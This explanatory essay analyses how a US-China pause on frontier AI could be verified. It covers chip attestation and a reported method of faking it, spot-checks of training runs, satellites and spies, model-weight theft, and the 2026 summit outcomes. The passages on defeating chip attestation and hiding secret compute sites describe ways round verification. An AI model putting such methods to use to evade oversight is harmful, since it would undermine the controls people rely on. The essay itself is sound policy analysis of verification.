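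Some Nvidia chips can already confirm that they are running in a protected mode. Nvidia designed this to protect customers from the cloud company that houses their data, not to protect an inspector from a government that owns the building. In October 2025 academic researchers showed that a device costing less than $1,000 could extract secret keys from the processors that work alongside the chips, and they used those keys to fake the confirmation. Distrust of foreign chips is a problem too. In July 2025, after American lawmakers proposed location tracking for exported chips, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors". Nvidia denied having any. Washington would presumably be just as suspicious of reports from Huawei's chips.

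The most informative method is to repeat part of a training run. During the run, the laboratory saves the weights at regular intervals and gives the inspector a digital fingerprint of each copy. The fingerprint reveals nothing useful about the weights but would expose any later change to them. A sealed computer then picks some intervals at random, repeats the training and checks whether it gets the same result. If 5 percent of the laboratory's record is false, checking 60 random intervals gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false entry. The results rarely match exactly, because the order in which chips add numbers affects the rounding. The inspector therefore has to accept small differences, which a skilled cheater might exploit.

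Checks attached to chips work only on chips that the inspector knows about. Epoch AI's low and high estimates of the chips smuggled into China differ by more chips than the world's biggest data centre contains, so nobody could draw up a reliable list of China's chips without Chinese help. If each of the six layers had an independent 20 percent chance of catching a violation, together they would catch it 74 percent of the time. But a secret site would escape all three chip-based layers, and the other three would catch the site only 49 percent of the time.

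Stolen weights make small secret sites much more dangerous. A cluster of 1,000 H100s could run about 60 copies of a trillion-weight model, and it needs about 1.4 megawatts, which an ordinary industrial building can supply. The checks that Baker and colleagues propose are for much larger operations. They could help stop a thief from training a successor, but probably not from using the stolen model for hacking.

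### Spies as inspectors

Intelligence services can also check whether a rival is keeping an agreement. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences and long-range missiles without letting in each other's inspectors. Both relied largely on spy satellites and promised not to interfere with them or hide what the satellites were meant to monitor. In 1983 American satellites spotted a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia that violated the missile-defence treaty, and in 1989 the Soviet government admitted the violation.

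Satellites were much less useful for detecting biological weapons, which the two countries also promised to give up in 1972. The Soviet Union secretly built a programme that employed tens of thousands of people, partly in institutes that looked civilian. Western governments had suspicions but learned its true scale only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Satellites can see a very large AI training site, as they could the Krasnoyarsk radar, but finding a few rooms of chips running a stolen model would probably take a spy or a defector, as with a germ laboratory.

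A satellite can photograph a data centre but cannot copy the models inside it, while a hacker who breaks into a laboratory's network to see what its chips are doing may be able to. If the laboratory catches the intruder, it can see which files were opened, but not whether the intruder meant to check for cheating or steal the weights. The watched state will probably assume theft. It may treat the intrusion as a breach and leave the agreement, even if its rival was only trying to verify compliance.

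Whistleblowers can be punished as spies. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's nuclear centre, gave a British newspaper photographs and details of the centre's secret weapons work. He served 18 years in prison for treason and espionage. An AI agreement could protect people who report violations to inspectors, but a laboratory would worry that they might also hand over its training methods.

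Even talks can provide intelligence. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials said that AI safety talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. China can presumably learn as much about the United States, so both sides have a reason to say little.

A laboratory that tightens security to protect its weights can unintentionally make an agreement less stable, because cheating becomes harder to detect. In Gan's game, cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of discovering it in time reaches 32 percent. Suppose inspections and spying each have an independent 20 percent chance of catching it. Together they have a 36 percent chance, which is enough to deter cheating. If tighter security halves the spies' chance to 10 percent, the combined chance falls to 28 percent, and cheating becomes worthwhile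 again.

States can partly avoid this by protecting some information and leaving other information open. The nuclear arms treaty of 1991 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from encrypting most of the data their missiles transmitted during test flights, so each could measure the other's missiles without seeing their blueprints. An AI agreement could similarly require data centres to publish their power use and chip counts, and to let the other side confirm the figures, while the model weights stay on isolated networks.

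### Does a pause need secure weights first?

The case for securing weights first is strongest when the pause is long. If better security cuts the monthly chance of theft from 5 percent to 1 percent, the leader's chance of keeping its weights safe for two years rises from 29 to 79 percent. For a six-month pause, it rises only from 74 to 94 percent.

Checks on chips also affect how much security a pause needs. If the checks reliably stop the follower from training on the stolen model, theft can bring the follower level with the leader but cannot put it ahead. The leader might accept that risk for a while, particularly if it thinks the race is very dangerous. If the follower can train in secret, the leader could lose its lead within months of a theft.

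If a pause had to wait for SL5, the security level meant to stop theft by the most capable states, it could not begin before 2028, even on the hopeful timetable of the task force designing SL5. Satellites and power meters could be used sooner to detect very large training runs. A pause of several months on the largest runs therefore looks possible before the weights are fully secure, and laboratories could use the time to improve their defences. They could start by moving unreleased models, which no customers depend on, to computers with no outside connection. A pause of several years would be hard to recommend to a leader whose weights a foreign state could still steal.

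Securing weights first would also give the leader an excuse to delay. A government that did not want to pause could always say its laboratories were not secure enough yet, just as it could say its lead was not large enough.

### Could states promise not to steal models?

The United States and China have already made a promise of this kind. In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would carry out or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by hacking "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". The United States had charged five Chinese military officers with commercial hacking the year before and was threatening sanctions as Xi's visit approached.

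Chinese hacking did decline. FireEye, a security company, counted more than 60 break-ins by suspected Chinese groups in February 2013 and fewer than 10 in May 2016. But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement, so the American charges and Xi's reorganisation of the military may explain much of it. The remaining groups were also more careful, and the count leaves out break-ins that nobody discovered. CrowdStrike, another security company, reported new attempts to break into American technology and drug companies within days of the agreement.

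In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed. The next month American prosecutors charged two men with stealing business secrets for years in association with China's security ministry, and US officials said this broke the agreement. China denied the accusations. The agreement, backed by a believable threat of sanctions, probably helped reduce commercial hacking for a year or two, then lost its effect as relations got worse.

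The 2015 wording would not protect AI models well, because it allowed spying for national security. A government could say, perhaps truthfully, that it had stolen a model to learn how to defend its own networks. A new promise would have to ban copying weights for any purpose and deal separately with distillation, which companies carry out and Beijing calls normal business.

China would probably want something in return for agreeing to a ban on theft. The weights of many of its best models are free to download, so a ban would protect American companies much more than Chinese ones. Looser chip controls would be an obvious concession, but they would also help China make more use of any model it stole despite the ban.

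A ban on stealing models could be enforced only in some cases. If a company released a model built on stolen weights, the owner could compare the two files, since a copy usually still resembles the original after moderate further training. The owner couldn't do this if a spy agency kept its copy secret. A ban could still be worth having because the states could agree on a penalty in advance, and a theft discovered during a pause would be a clear violation.

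### The talks of 2026

The two governments discussed AI repeatedly in 2026, but nothing they announced required inspections. According to Chow, they agreed at a summit in Beijing in May to start a new round of talks on AI safety. At the September summit in Washington, they set up a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. They are almost identical, except that where the Chinese government writes "AI", the White House writes "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for it.

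A warning channel can work between states that do not trust each other, because each decides what to report. But a state that is cheating will not report itself. Two months after the summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the channel, which incidents would count or what should happen after a warning. It cites Christopher LaRoche's concern, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

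On 10 November Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said he also expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This exchange raises a milder form of the inspection problem, because a detailed account of how a laboratory tests its models can reveal what they can do. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested starting with limited, non-sensitive technical information, EconoTimes reports.

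Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Their governments described the results differently:

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | "Minimum" or "joint" guardrails, not defined | Closer coordination against AI's safety risks |
| Human control | People involved in every major military decision | AI always under human control, with no specific military rule |
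| Model theft | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Limit on AI development | None announced | None announced |

The phrase "minimum guardrails" comes from an NBC interview with Trump, in which he said he and Xi "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day he told reporters in Washington that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of what they would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. The Chinese account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not use the word "guardrails". In it, Xi calls for more communication and coordination to guard against AI's risks.

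The agreement on military decisions rests on Bessent's word. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he told CNBC that both leaders wanted a human involved in any major military operation and that this had "nothing to do with competition". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. It would extend a 2024 understanding between Joe Biden and Xi that people, not AI, should decide on the use of nuclear weapons. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Checking would be very hard because an inspector would have to see how each country's military commands its forces, which is among the last things either would show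 a rival.

The silence about model theft is striking, because American agencies had accused six Chinese companies of large-scale distillation only ten weeks before. Bessent said another spying accusation did not come up between Trump and Xi either. American security services reportedly suspected that a businesswoman who had an affair with Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, worked for Chinese intelligence. China called the claim a smear, and Nvidia's board said it had no reason to think company secrets had leaked. Leaving such disputes aside may have helped the summit go smoothly, but a serious agreement on restraint would have to deal with them.

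The incident channel could eventually help with that. After their 1972 arms control agreements, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a commission where officials could privately raise suspicions about compliance. American and Chinese officials could use a similar body for AI to ask about an unexplained data centre, or a Chinese model that looked suspiciously like an American one, before either government made a public accusation. Neither government has announced such a plan.

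Slow progress on simpler matters suggests that inspections are a long way off. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that talks between the American and Chinese militaries on a memorandum to prevent accidents were moving slowly by early December because American officials disagreed about it. China also resists joint nuclear arms talks with the United States and Russia. Chinese observers in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) call such talks unfair because China's arsenal is much smaller. Beijing could easily make the same objection to an AI agreement that froze the American lead. Cui Fan, a Chinese economist quoted by the newspaper, thinks Washington wants to manage the risks jointly and keep its technological advantage.

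Trump and Xi could next meet at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump first said Xi would attend, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026), but on 4 December he said only that China would be represented in some way, as myportal.gr's *Τραμπ* reports. After Shenzhen, Reuters expected a Miami meeting to deal with tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce.
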